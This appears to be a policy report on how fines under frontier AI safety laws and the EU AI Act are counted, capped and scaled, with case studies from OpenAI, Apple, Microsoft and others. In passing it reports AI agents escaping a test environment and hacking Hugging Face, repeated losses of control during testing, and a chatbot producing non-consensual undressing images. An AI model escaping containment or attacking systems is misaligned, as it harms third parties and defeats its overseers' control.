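A fine must exceed $400 million to deter the invented developer. The three state frontier laws each set a maximum fine per violation, which a court multiplies by the number of violations it finds. At California's maximum of $1 million, a court would have to find more than 400 violations in one missing assessment. What the law counts as one violation therefore affects the total as much as the dollar amount does.

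### The maximum fines in the three state laws

California's penalty clause, reproduced in full in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, ties the fine to severity but does not define what counts as one violation or mention how long a violation lasts. A court could treat a long violation as a more severe one, but only within the $1 million maximum.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cap the fine for a developer's first violation at $1 million and triple that cap, to $3 million, for each later one. New York's maximums were $10 million and $30 million until a 2026 amendment lowered them, according to Morrison Foerster. The hypothetical developer would have needed five days to earn back the original $10 million maximum for a first violation.

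A higher fine for later violations raises a second counting problem. Suppose New York sues over 12 violations in a single case. If the last 11 count as "subsequent", the maximum is $34 million. If a violation is subsequent only when it follows an earlier judgment, the maximum is $12 million.

New York separately requires large developers to have a current disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts. A large developer that operates without one owes $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, after notice and a hearing. Over 100 days, the daily fine comes to $100,000, which the hypothetical developer earns in about 70 minutes.

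### Three models without risk tiers

An accusation against OpenAI shows how much a fine can depend on what counts as one violation. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the safety framework that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply.

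The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without assigning any tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) lists the models as a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards, the safety reports OpenAI releases with its models, do not mention the tiers.

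A court that accepted the allegation could count the violations in at least five ways:

| What counts as one violation | Number by 14 September 2026 | Maximum fine in California |
|---|---|---|
| The decision not to assign tiers | 1 | $1 million |
| Each model | 3 | $3 million |
| Each model and category | 12 | $12 million |
| Each model and day | 135 to 194 | $135 million to $194 million |
| Each model, category and day | 540 to 776 | $540 million to $776 million |

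The daily counts run from each model's release through the date of Forlini's article, including both days. Astra's count is 12 days, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. This report has only the month of release for the other two models, so the count is between 46 and 76 days for GPT-5.6 and between 77 and 106 for its preview. These figures assume all three models stayed available. If the full version of GPT-5.6 replaced the preview, the preview's count would stop in July.

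Counting by model has the firmest basis, because OpenAI's promise applies to each new model. Counting by category is also plausible, since each tier is a separate finding with its own safeguards. Counting by day has a much weaker basis. California's water pollution law, for example, expressly sets fines per day, so OpenAI could argue that legislators would have done the same in SB 53 if they had wanted daily fines.

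A prosecutor could also count each breached duty as a separate violation. If the missing tiers meant that the transparency reports lacked required assessment results, each model would involve both a non-compliant document and a breach of the framework, so three models would yield six violations.

OpenAI denies breaking the law and told Forlini that it is "confident" in its compliance. It assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

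This defence is stronger for some categories than for others. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level under the older policy, so it may have omitted little more than a label for the cyber tier. The Midas Project says the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. If so, OpenAI may have omitted the analysis as well as the label. A court counting by category could impose a small fine for the cyber omission and a large one for loss of control. If it counted by model, it could impose only one fine for both, of at most $1 million.

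In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher argues that $1 million per violation does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. But a company's value is a poor measure of what it gained from one breach. $12 million in fines could be more than enough if OpenAI had already done the analysis and only needed to publish the tiers, but would probably be far too little if a proper loss-of-control assessment would have delayed Astra by weeks.

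### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It also said it had no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

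Here a court would have to interpret the company's promise before it could count violations. If the promise covered the model, the court could count the release as one violation or count each missing safeguard separately. The answer depends on a sentence that the company wrote and explained only in the safety report it published with the model.

### What the Attorney General has done

In February, the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. By the end of September, it had served OpenAI with a subpoena about a different matter and was monitoring compliance across the industry, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

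That matter was a cyberattack in July 2026, in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over it on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

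The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is 1/400 of SB 53's maximum, so the total depends almost entirely on how violations are counted. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations by each defendant would cost $400,000. About 700 agents took part in the July attack, and counting each agent as a violation would bring the total to $3.5 million. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading its users, and if a court counted one million users as separate violations, the maximum would be $5 billion.

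Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, raises the same problem with a larger fine. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### Multiplying by people or works

California courts have long had to decide what counts as one violation when a statute doesn't say. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about encyclopaedia sellers, the state Supreme Court counted one violation per person who heard false claims, rather than one per claim. In 2020 a trial court fined Johnson & Johnson about $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations of two consumer laws. An appeal court reduced the total to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what sales staff told doctors in conversation.

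Copyright law also sets damages per work, letting owners claim between $750 and $30,000 for each one a defendant copied unlawfully, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading their books from two pirate libraries, and in September 2025 the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. Had Anthropic lost at trial, the damages could have been between $360 million and $72 billion. If the law had counted each library as one infringement, the maximum would have been $300,000.

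The $1.5 billion is compensation to copyright owners, not a fine, but it shows how large a total a per-work or per-person unit can produce. Such a unit makes sense when a court can list a separate harm for each person or work. A missing risk assessment harms no identifiable person, and the danger it might have revealed falls on people who may never use the model.

A legislature could still base the fine on the number of users. If the hypothetical developer had 50 million users, a fine of just over $8 per user would exceed $400 million. But the fine would rise with the model's popularity. A model with a few thousand users, all of them skilled hackers, could be far more dangerous than a popular chatbot, yet its developer would pay a tiny fine.

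### Incidents and omissions

A single fine for each violation works best when the violation is already over. A possible example is Google's February 2026 update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which it released without publishing a new risk evaluation. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, and Gallagher suspects the updated mode had already been running on that model. Google says its existing evaluations applied and that it ran further ones before launch. If Google did breach its framework, the breach ended after seven days.

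OpenAI's missing tiers are different because OpenAI could still assign them. If each model counts as one violation, the maximum fine stays at $3 million whether OpenAI assigns them after a week or never, unless the law treats each day as a new violation.

Incidents also need a definition before anyone can count them. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. Fines could have totaled up to $80 million if all 80 losses of control had been reportable and OpenAI had reported none, but there may well have been no violations if even the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold.

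In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Broader reporting would give authorities more incidents to count and make it more important to choose the right thing to fine.

### When a report leads to a fine

SB 53 fines developers for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. This is sensible, because fining companies for every incident they report would encourage them to hide incidents. But a developer can still be fined if its report shows that it broke its own framework.

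Suppose an incident reveals one such breach. A developer that reports it risks a $1 million fine. One that stays silent risks $2 million if the authorities find out, $1 million for the breach and $1 million for the missing report. Based on the maximum fines alone, silence is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 50%. In New York and Illinois, the missing report could count as a subsequent violation, which would raise the total to $4 million and lower the threshold to 25%.

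California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows the same tension. The state is using the company's admission of more than 80 incidents as evidence against it, and OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses OpenAI of holding back "the full universe of incidents", according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI says that its efforts to deal with the problem have been extensive and transparent, and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Rival companies could conclude that it is dangerous to admit to incidents, or that it is dangerous to disclose only some of them.

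In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell encourage self-reporting by charging violators that report themselves slightly less than the fine they would expect if they stayed silent. If the fine for a violation is $10 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected fine is $2 million, so a violator that reports itself should pay just under $2 million.

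Deterrence barely changes, as with the EPA's discount for violators that confess. The authority saves money because it no longer has to investigate the companies that come forward. Risk-averse companies also benefit, since they exchange a small chance of a large fine for the certainty of a small one.

One objection to the discount is that a company pays only $2 million for a $10 million violation. A legislature that wants companies to pay the full $10 million can instead add a separate fine for concealment. If the chance of discovery is 20%, this fine must exceed $40 million. A company that stays silent then has a 20% chance of paying more than $50 million in total, so it expects to pay more than the $10 million it would pay by reporting. Companies will therefore report and pay the full $10 million, which gives them more reason to prevent the violation.

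The weakness of this approach is that the concealment fine must be very large when concealment is hard to detect. If the chance of discovery is 2%, that fine must exceed $490 million. The discount still works at 2%, although a company that reports would pay less than $200,000. For AI incidents, a practical compromise would be a small fine or none for a prompt report, and a concealment fine many times larger than the fine for the underlying breach. SB 53 cannot produce that difference because its $1 million maximum applies to both.

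Kaplow and Shavell's model also assumes that violators know what they have done. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it. A company that barely monitors its models will find and report few incidents, so fines that depend on discovery can discourage monitoring. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2000 that punishing companies for what they uncover when auditing their own pollution can discourage them from auditing.

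New York's reporting deadline addresses part of this problem. According to Morrison Foerster, the 72 hours can begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot delay by refusing to reach a conclusion. It can still avoid learning the facts, which a separate duty to monitor, with its own fine, would address. OpenAI itself asked California in August to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

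### Writing the unit into the law

No single unit suits every duty, so a legislature should name one for each:

| Breach | Suitable unit | What the law should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete model report | Each model | Whether a preview and the full release are one model |
| Broken framework commitment | Each commitment, for each model | Whether four missing tiers are one breach or four |
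| Unreported incident | Each incident | Whether an attack by 700 agents is one incident |
| False statement | Each published statement | Whether repeating it is a new violation |
| Missing yearly audit | Each audit year | When a late audit becomes a missing one |

The law should also say whether an omission that breaches two duties counts twice, and whether related companies pay separately. In California's suit, naming two OpenAI entities doubles the possible penalty. If fines rise for later violations, the law should say when the higher fines begin. Notice is a better starting point than a court judgment, because a case can take years and a developer could release several more models before it ends.

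A bad definition of one violation is often easy to spot by applying it to a realistic case. If two competent lawyers can calculate fines of $1 million and $776 million from the same facts, the legislature has left the size of the fine to the court. The fine is also hard to predict, and a company that expects the low figure will not be deterred by the possibility of the high one.

A unit is also suspect if the violator can lower the count without behaving any better. If the unit is a model, a developer can release one large update instead of three small ones, or call a new model a new version of an old one. If the unit is a framework commitment, the developer can promise less. Gallagher writes that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect. That framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the company's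 more detailed safety policy remains voluntary.

Counting each broken commitment as a violation would penalise developers with the most detailed frameworks. OpenAI, whose framework has four categories, could commit 12 violations with three models, while a developer that promised one overall judgement per model could commit only three. A legislature can prevent this by deciding which commitments every framework must include. California's November recommendations are a step towards this, since the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers.

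## Daily fines: setting the rate and deciding when counting starts and stops

A legislature setting a daily fine must choose the rate, the day counting starts, and the proof required to stop the count. It may also cap the total or have the rate rise over time.

Four American AI measures besides the FRONTIER Act contain daily fines. S. 2938, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a federal testing programme and provide code, data and weights on request. New York's RAISE Act uses a daily fine to enforce its disclosure statement requirement. California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, requires large AI services to mark the images, video and audio they generate. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as building a system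 to encourage suicide.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Daily fine | Fine for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Bill before the Senate | At least $1 million | At least $100 million |
| RAISE Act, disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| SB 942 | In operation since 2 August 2026 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| TRAIGA | In force since 1 January 2026 | $2,000 to $40,000, if the company does not correct the violation | $200,000 to $4 million |

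### The rate

A daily fine has to exceed $2 million to stop the hypothetical developer. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938, U.S. Congress, 2025) comes closest to that. It sets a minimum of $1 million a day and no maximum, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million a day.

At the minimum rate of $1 million a day, the hypothetical developer would still keep half of its daily gain, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the rate as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. A developer that withholds its weights and releases the model anyway arguably breaches two provisions, which would raise the minimum to $2 million a day and only cancel the gain. A court could go higher, but the bill gives it no factors for choosing a figure. The minimum is also the same for companies of every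 size, so a start-up with a covered model would owe at least $1 million a day. EU law avoids this problem by limiting daily fines to a share of turnover.

A developer gains almost nothing by not filing, because it can keep selling its model while it fills in the form, so comparing New York's $1,000 a day with a gain of $2 million is a little unfair. The exception is a developer that wants to hide an owner, which would pay $365,000 a year in fines to do so. SB 942's rate is harder to defend. If visible labels drive customers away, an image service could easily gain more by leaving them off than the $1.8 million a year it would owe.

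Apple's dispute with the Dutch competition authority, ACM, shows how hard it is to know in advance whether a rate is high enough. In August 2021 ACM ordered Apple to let dating apps in the Netherlands use other companies' payment systems. Apple had two months to comply or it would owe €5 million a week, up to €50 million. Apple went to court, and the weekly payments began in January 2022. When the fifth was due, ACM complained that Apple had "refused to put forward any serious proposals" (MacRumors, 2022). Apple reached the €50 million maximum, and in June 2022 ACM accepted that the company had complied.

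Apple's commission on dating apps in a country of 18 million people was almost certainly less than €5 million a week. Apple probably held out because a concession in one country would be hard to refuse in the next. An AI developer could reason the same way, since delaying one model for an assessment means delaying later models too. An authority will struggle to estimate how much the company would lose from those later delays, but it can see when a company keeps incurring the fine and offers nothing new. It should be able to raise the rate after two or three such payments.

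### The first day that counts

Suppose the fine is $2.5 million a day, and a developer receives notice on day 40 of a violation that ends on day 100. The developer owes $250 million if the count starts with the violation and $150 million if it starts with notice. If the count starts only after a 60-day correction period following notice, the developer owes nothing.

Texas law comes close to that last result. *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (Texas Legislature, 2025) requires the state's Attorney General to give written notice and wait 60 days before suing. A company that corrects the violation in that time pays no penalty, even for the days before notice. A developer notified on day 40 could continue until day 99, gain $198 million and pay nothing. A developer that doesn't correct the violation owes a fine for each day the violation continues, but the statute does not specify whether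 the 60 days count.

TRAIGA also protects a company that discovers a violation through its own testing, which gives companies a reason to look for problems. But the clause, read literally, does not require them to fix what they find.

SB 942 counts every day of violation and requires no notice. New York's fine requires notice and a hearing, but the State Senate text charges for each day without a filing, so the count can probably start from the first such day. S. 2938 also counts each day of the violation. But if a developer ignores a request for its weights, it is unclear when counting starts, because the bill sets no deadline for answering. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, criticises the bill for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. Officials cannot ask for the weights of a model they do not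 know exists, so the count never starts.

Regulators often start the count late even when they know about the breach. In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to give rivals the technical information they needed to make server software work with Windows. In December 2005 the Commission warned of fines of up to $2.5 million a day, according to JURIST's *EU imposes landmark fine on Microsoft for non-compliance with antitrust ruling* (2006). The European Commission's *Commission imposes penalty payment of €280.5 million on Microsoft* (2006) announced the first of these fines, which Out-Law News reported as €1.5 million for each of 187 days. The count began in mid-December 2005, so Microsoft paid no daily fines for the first 21 months after the order.

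The French data protection authority, CNIL, was similarly slow with Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the web. It gave Clearview formal notice in November 2021. In October 2022 it fined the company €20 million and allowed it two more months to stop collecting data on people in France and delete what it held. A penalty of €100,000 a day began only after those two months, more than a year after the notice. In 2023 the CNIL charged Clearview €5.2 million, or 52 days' worth. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, says that European privacy law does not apply to it, and it does not appear to have paid either sum.

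A correction period is reasonable when a company may have misread an unclear duty. It should last about as long as the correction takes, which would be 20 days for the hypothetical developer's assessment. The law can also require a company that misses the deadline to pay the fine for the days in the correction period. Some violations are too dangerous for any correction period. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, emergency orders give no opportunity to cure when the risk is too imminent to allow one.

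### Proof that the violation has ended

A developer that has failed to publish an assessment can end the violation by publishing it. But if it publishes two vague pages, someone has to decide whether the daily fines stop. At $2.5 million a day, a disagreement over one month involves $75 million in fines.

Apple and ACM disagreed in this way for months. ACM rejected Apple's first correction in January 2022, partly because dating apps could only register their "interest" in other payment systems. It also objected that Apple made them choose between a payment system inside the app and a link to one outside. Apple then required developers to build a separate app for the Dutch market and showed users warnings about other payment methods.

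A Rotterdam court ruled on these corrections in June 2025. According to Bird & Bird's *A swipe at Apple's power*, the court found the separate app disproportionate and the warnings unjustified, and upheld the full €50 million. But it also held that Apple had to offer only one of the two payment routes, so ACM was wrong to require both. If the payment routes had been ACM's only objection to Apple's correction, the court might not have upheld the fines.

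Out-Law News reported that Microsoft said 300 people were working on the documentation, and that the Commission checked it with help from Neil Barrett, a trustee Microsoft had nominated. The dispute then moved from the documentation to its price, and the Commission found that Microsoft had charged rivals unreasonable prices for the information until 22 October 2007. In February 2008 it imposed a second penalty payment, of €899 million, according to EUbusiness (2008). A developer could similarly obstruct an AI safety law by publishing its assessment with the important results blacked out.

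TRAIGA specifies what a company must send to show that it has corrected a violation: a written statement, documents that explain how it did so, and any changes to internal policy needed to prevent a repeat. But the company itself certifies the correction, and the fine for breaking the promises in that statement is $10,000 to $12,000, less than one day's fine at the top rate.

In March 2026, a Dutch court ordered Elon Musk's companies xAI and X to stop the chatbot Grok from producing images that undress people in the Netherlands without their consent. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the companies must explain in writing how they have complied. The explanation goes to Offlimits, the organisation that sued them, which has a reason to check it. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits went to court because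 it thought regulators were moving too slowly.

These disputes suggest that the notice should state what counts as a correction. For a missing assessment, the notice could list the risks the developer must cover and the results it must publish. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require emergency orders to state the conditions for lifting them. The authority also needs a deadline, perhaps ten working days, for accepting or rejecting a correction. If the days spent waiting for that decision count toward the fine only when the authority rejects the correction, a developer cannot pause the fine by submitting a worthless document, and one that did the work properly is not fined for the authority's delay.

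### Several violations on the same day

A single day can contain more than one violation. In *Environment Texas v. ExxonMobil*, environmental groups sued Exxon under the federal Clean Air Act over emissions from its industrial complex in Baytown, Texas. In 2017 the trial judge counted 16,386 days of violation over about eight years, or fewer than 3,000 calendar days. One release of gas could exceed several limits, and the judge counted each limit separately for each day.

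The maximum fine for that many days was about $573 million, but the judge imposed $19.95 million, or 3.5% of that. An appeal court then told him to count only the violations for which the groups could show a sufficient connection to their members' injuries. He cut the count by 78%, to 3,651, but the fine by only 29%, to $14.25 million. He had based the amount largely on what Exxon saved by delaying pollution controls, so the number of days mainly affected the maximum. The full appeal court left the $14.25 million fine in place in December 2024.

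Under the FRONTIER Act, a missing assessment that breaches both the framework and the reporting duty could count as two violations a day, with a maximum fine of $2 million a day. But a judge who imposed 3.5% of the maximum would fine the developer $70,000 a day. A minimum rate like the one in S. 2938 prevents reductions that large.

California and New York legislators specified daily penalties in other clauses, which makes it harder to read a daily count into their frontier AI laws. California rewrote SB 942's penalty clause in 2025, the year it passed SB 53. The new clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.4*, treats each day as "a discrete violation", wording that SB 53 lacks. New York's legislators set a daily fine for the disclosure statement but not for the RAISE Act's main safety duties. Both contrasts would help OpenAI argue against a daily count for its missing risk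 tiers.

### Caps on the total

A cap ends the financial pressure on the day the company reaches it. Dividing the cap by the rate gives the number of days for which the fine works:

| Rule or order | Rate | Cap | Time until the fine stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pipeline safety law | $200,000 a day | $2 million for a related series of violations | 10 days |
| Texas business code, section 323.003 | $2,000 a day | $60,000 | 30 days |
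| Dutch order against Apple | €5 million a week | €50 million | 10 weeks |
| Texas data broker law | $100 a day | $10,000 in 12 months | 100 days |
| Dutch order on Grok | €100,000 a day for each company | €10 million for each company | 100 days |

The pipeline fines are the amounts in the statute, which the government raises with inflation. After an operator has ignored a safety rule for ten days, the fine for that series of violations reaches its $2 million cap, and the operator can ignore the rule for the rest of the year without adding to it. The hypothetical developer would earn back the full $2 million in a day.

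Some caps apply to each company instead of the whole group. The Grok order covers three companies, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026), so together they could owe up to €30 million. The order also bars them from offering Grok on X while they are in breach, as Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reported. That restriction has no cap and may well matter more to them than the fine.

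Legislators cap totals so that a modest breach does not bankrupt a company. A cap weakens deterrence less if the authority can impose a new order once the company reaches it. When Apple incurred its tenth payment in March 2022, ACM warned that another order might follow, with higher penalties. Apple had revised its proposal that weekend, and it complied about 11 weeks later without a second order. It owed nothing for those 11 weeks, but it had reason to think that further delay would be expensive. Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 509.008* (2023) sets out the Texas data broker cap, which covers all fines on the same broker within 12 months. Once a broker reaches it, the state cannot impose more under that section until the period ends.

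### Rates that rise

An authority that does not know what a company gains can start with a moderate rate and raise it until the company complies. The Commission tried this with Microsoft. When it charged €1.5 million a day for past delay, it also threatened €3 million a day from the end of July 2006, according to Mail & Guardian's *EU fines Microsoft €280m in antitrust stand-off* (2006). The second penalty payment covered 488 days and averaged about €1.8 million a day. The Commission had also charged less than the maximum it threatened in 2005. A company that notices this pattern will take the next threat less seriously.

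An American court set the increases in a daily fine in advance. In January 2023 prosecutors served Twitter with a warrant for data from Donald Trump's account. Twitter withheld the data while it challenged an order barring it from telling Trump about the warrant. On 7 February Judge Beryl Howell gave the company until that afternoon to comply, after which it would owe $50,000 for the first day, with the daily rate doubling each day after that. Twitter finished handing over the data two days later. It owed $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000 for the three days it was late, a total of $350,000. An appeals court upheld the fine that July.

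On the same schedule, the invented developer's daily fine would exceed its $2 million daily gain on the seventh day. By the ninth, its total fine would exceed its total gain from the violation. But daily doubling suits a task that a company can finish in hours. If the developer needed 20 days to complete its assessment and kept the model on the market during that time, it would owe more than $52 billion.

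A slower schedule could start at $1 million a day and double every two weeks. The total fine would catch up with the developer's total gain after five weeks. A developer that knew the schedule would do best to stop after two weeks, when its gain would exceed its fines by $14 million. It would keep that money because the authority, unable to measure the gain, had set the starting fine below it. The authority could recover the money with a fixed fine.

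### Late bills and appeals

A daily fine also deters less if the authority lets many days accumulate before billing the company. Apple's total grew publicly every week, whereas Microsoft received the bill for its 488 days in a single decision, four months after the last of them. Microsoft's two penalty payments together covered 675 of the roughly 1,300 days between the original order and 22 October 2007. According to King & Wood Mallesons, Microsoft met all the order's requirements after the 2008 decision and made the information available free of charge.

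Waiting can also reduce the fine. In 2012 the EU's General Court cut Microsoft's second payment from €899 million to €860 million because the Commission had told the company in a letter that it could keep certain restrictions on open-source products until 17 September 2007 (Agence Europe, *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced*, 2012). An authority can avoid both problems by billing every month and listing what the developer still has to do. If it temporarily tolerates part of the breach, it should state in writing whether those days count.

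Appeals weaken a daily fine more when they stop the count than when they only postpone payment. Microsoft's appeal against the 2008 fine took four years, but the fine was for past conduct, so only money was at stake. Apple's appeals have shielded ongoing conduct from fines. The order of August 2021 also covered the commission that Apple charges dating apps, and a judge suspended that part in December 2021. The Rotterdam court lifted the suspension in June 2025, and ACM warned of a new penalty of €5 million a week. Apple appealed again. In March 2026 ACM postponed enforcement until six weeks after the final ruling, partly because Apple was also discussing its fees with the European Commission. More than four years after the order, Apple could still leave the commission unchanged without being fined.

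If an appeal stopped the count of days, each year of litigation would be worth $730 million to the hypothetical developer, so it would appeal even with a weak case. The remedy is to keep counting days during the appeal and cancel the fine if the developer wins. Twitter's fine kept growing while it withheld the data, so it handed over the data first and argued its case afterwards.

This rule is hard on a developer with a good defence. A year's litigation at $2.5 million a day would put more than $900 million at risk, so the developer might obey a mistaken order rather than contest it. Courts would therefore have to decide these cases in weeks. TRAIGA caps fines at $40,000 a day, yet it already lets companies ask for an expedited hearing if they believe in good faith that they have complied.

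## Fines set as a share of revenue

The American daily fines are in dollars, while EU law sets most of its maximum fines for companies as a percentage of annual revenue. One per cent of the hypothetical developer's annual revenue is $200 million, so a fine of just over 2% would deter its 100-day violation.

Suppose a violation adds a share k of the developer's daily revenue to its profit, lasts T days and has a chance p of leading to a fine. The fine deters the violation if its share of annual revenue, s, meets this condition:

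**s > (k × T) ÷ (365 × p)**

The invented developer gains $2 million on daily revenue of about $55 million, so k is 3.65% and s must exceed 2%. A developer with ten times the revenue and ten times the gain needs the same percentage. The main attraction of a revenue-linked penalty is that it continues to deter a growing company without new legislation, as long as the gain grows in proportion to revenue.

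### Which revenue counts

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT's handling of personal data. OpenAI challenged the fine in court and said the amount was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy in the relevant period, which implies revenue of about €750,000. EU privacy law caps fines for the most serious violations at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A cap of 4% of Italian revenue alone would have limited the fine to about €30,000.

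Worldwide revenue is a better basis for fining AI developers than revenue from one country, because a developer builds a single model for all its markets and profits in all of them from releasing it early. But several governments may fine the developer for the same gain. If five governments each fined it 3% of worldwide revenue for the same missing assessment, it would owe 15%.

The law must also specify whose revenue counts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* interprets the AI Act's fines as a share of the whole group's turnover. But Article 101, which covers model developers, refers only to the "provider", while the clause on prohibited practices uses "undertaking", the EU term for an economic unit that can span several companies. A subsidiary's lawyers could use that difference to argue for a smaller revenue base.

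A fine's size relative to turnover can depend heavily on which companies' revenue is counted, as the case of the social network X shows. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the Commission was considering counting the revenue of Elon Musk's other private companies, including SpaceX, when it fined X under the Digital Services Act. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. X publishes no accounts, but based on a rough outside estimate of about $2.5 billion in revenue, the fine was over 5% of turnover, close to the law's 6% maximum. Adding SpaceX's revenue of roughly $15 billion would bring it below 1%. SpaceX has since bought xAI, which owns X. The Commission opened another investigation of X in January 2026, over sexual images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). SpaceX's revenue could now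 count towards the maximum fine in that case.

The choice of year matters most for companies that grow quickly. The AI Act uses the "preceding financial year", presumably the one before the Commission's decision, as in EU antitrust law. If the hypothetical developer had revenue of $8 billion in that year, 3% would be $240 million instead of $600 million. A legislature could reduce the lag by using revenue from the latest four quarters.

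A company may have no revenue in the relevant year. Britannia Alloys, a British member of a zinc phosphate cartel, had transferred its business before the European Commission fined it, and argued that the maximum fine should be based on its turnover of zero. In 2007 the EU's top court let the Commission use turnover from the company's last full year of normal trading. The same rule would probably apply to a developer that moved its models to a sister company.

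### The AI Act's fines for model developers

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to a developer that gives the Commission misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a request to fix a problem. The Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the 3% or €15 million figures.

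For the invented developer, 3% of revenue is $600 million. With a 50% chance of paying, the expected penalty is $300 million, which exceeds the $200 million gain. But if the violation lasts more than 150 days, the developer gains more than $300 million from it, so even the maximum fine leaves an expected profit.

The percentage only caps the fine. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice, but no formula sets how much the fine grows with duration. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) do not supply one either. A developer therefore knows that a longer violation may bring a larger fine but cannot calculate how much larger.

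Under the procedural rules, the Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing violation, the period starts only when the violation ends, so a developer cannot avoid a fine by continuing the violation until the time limit passes. Each step in an investigation restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time in court. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it makes a prima facie finding of a violation and finds a risk of serious damage.

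The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with developers as a "first tool of choice", to be followed by fines and withdrawal of the model if talks are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

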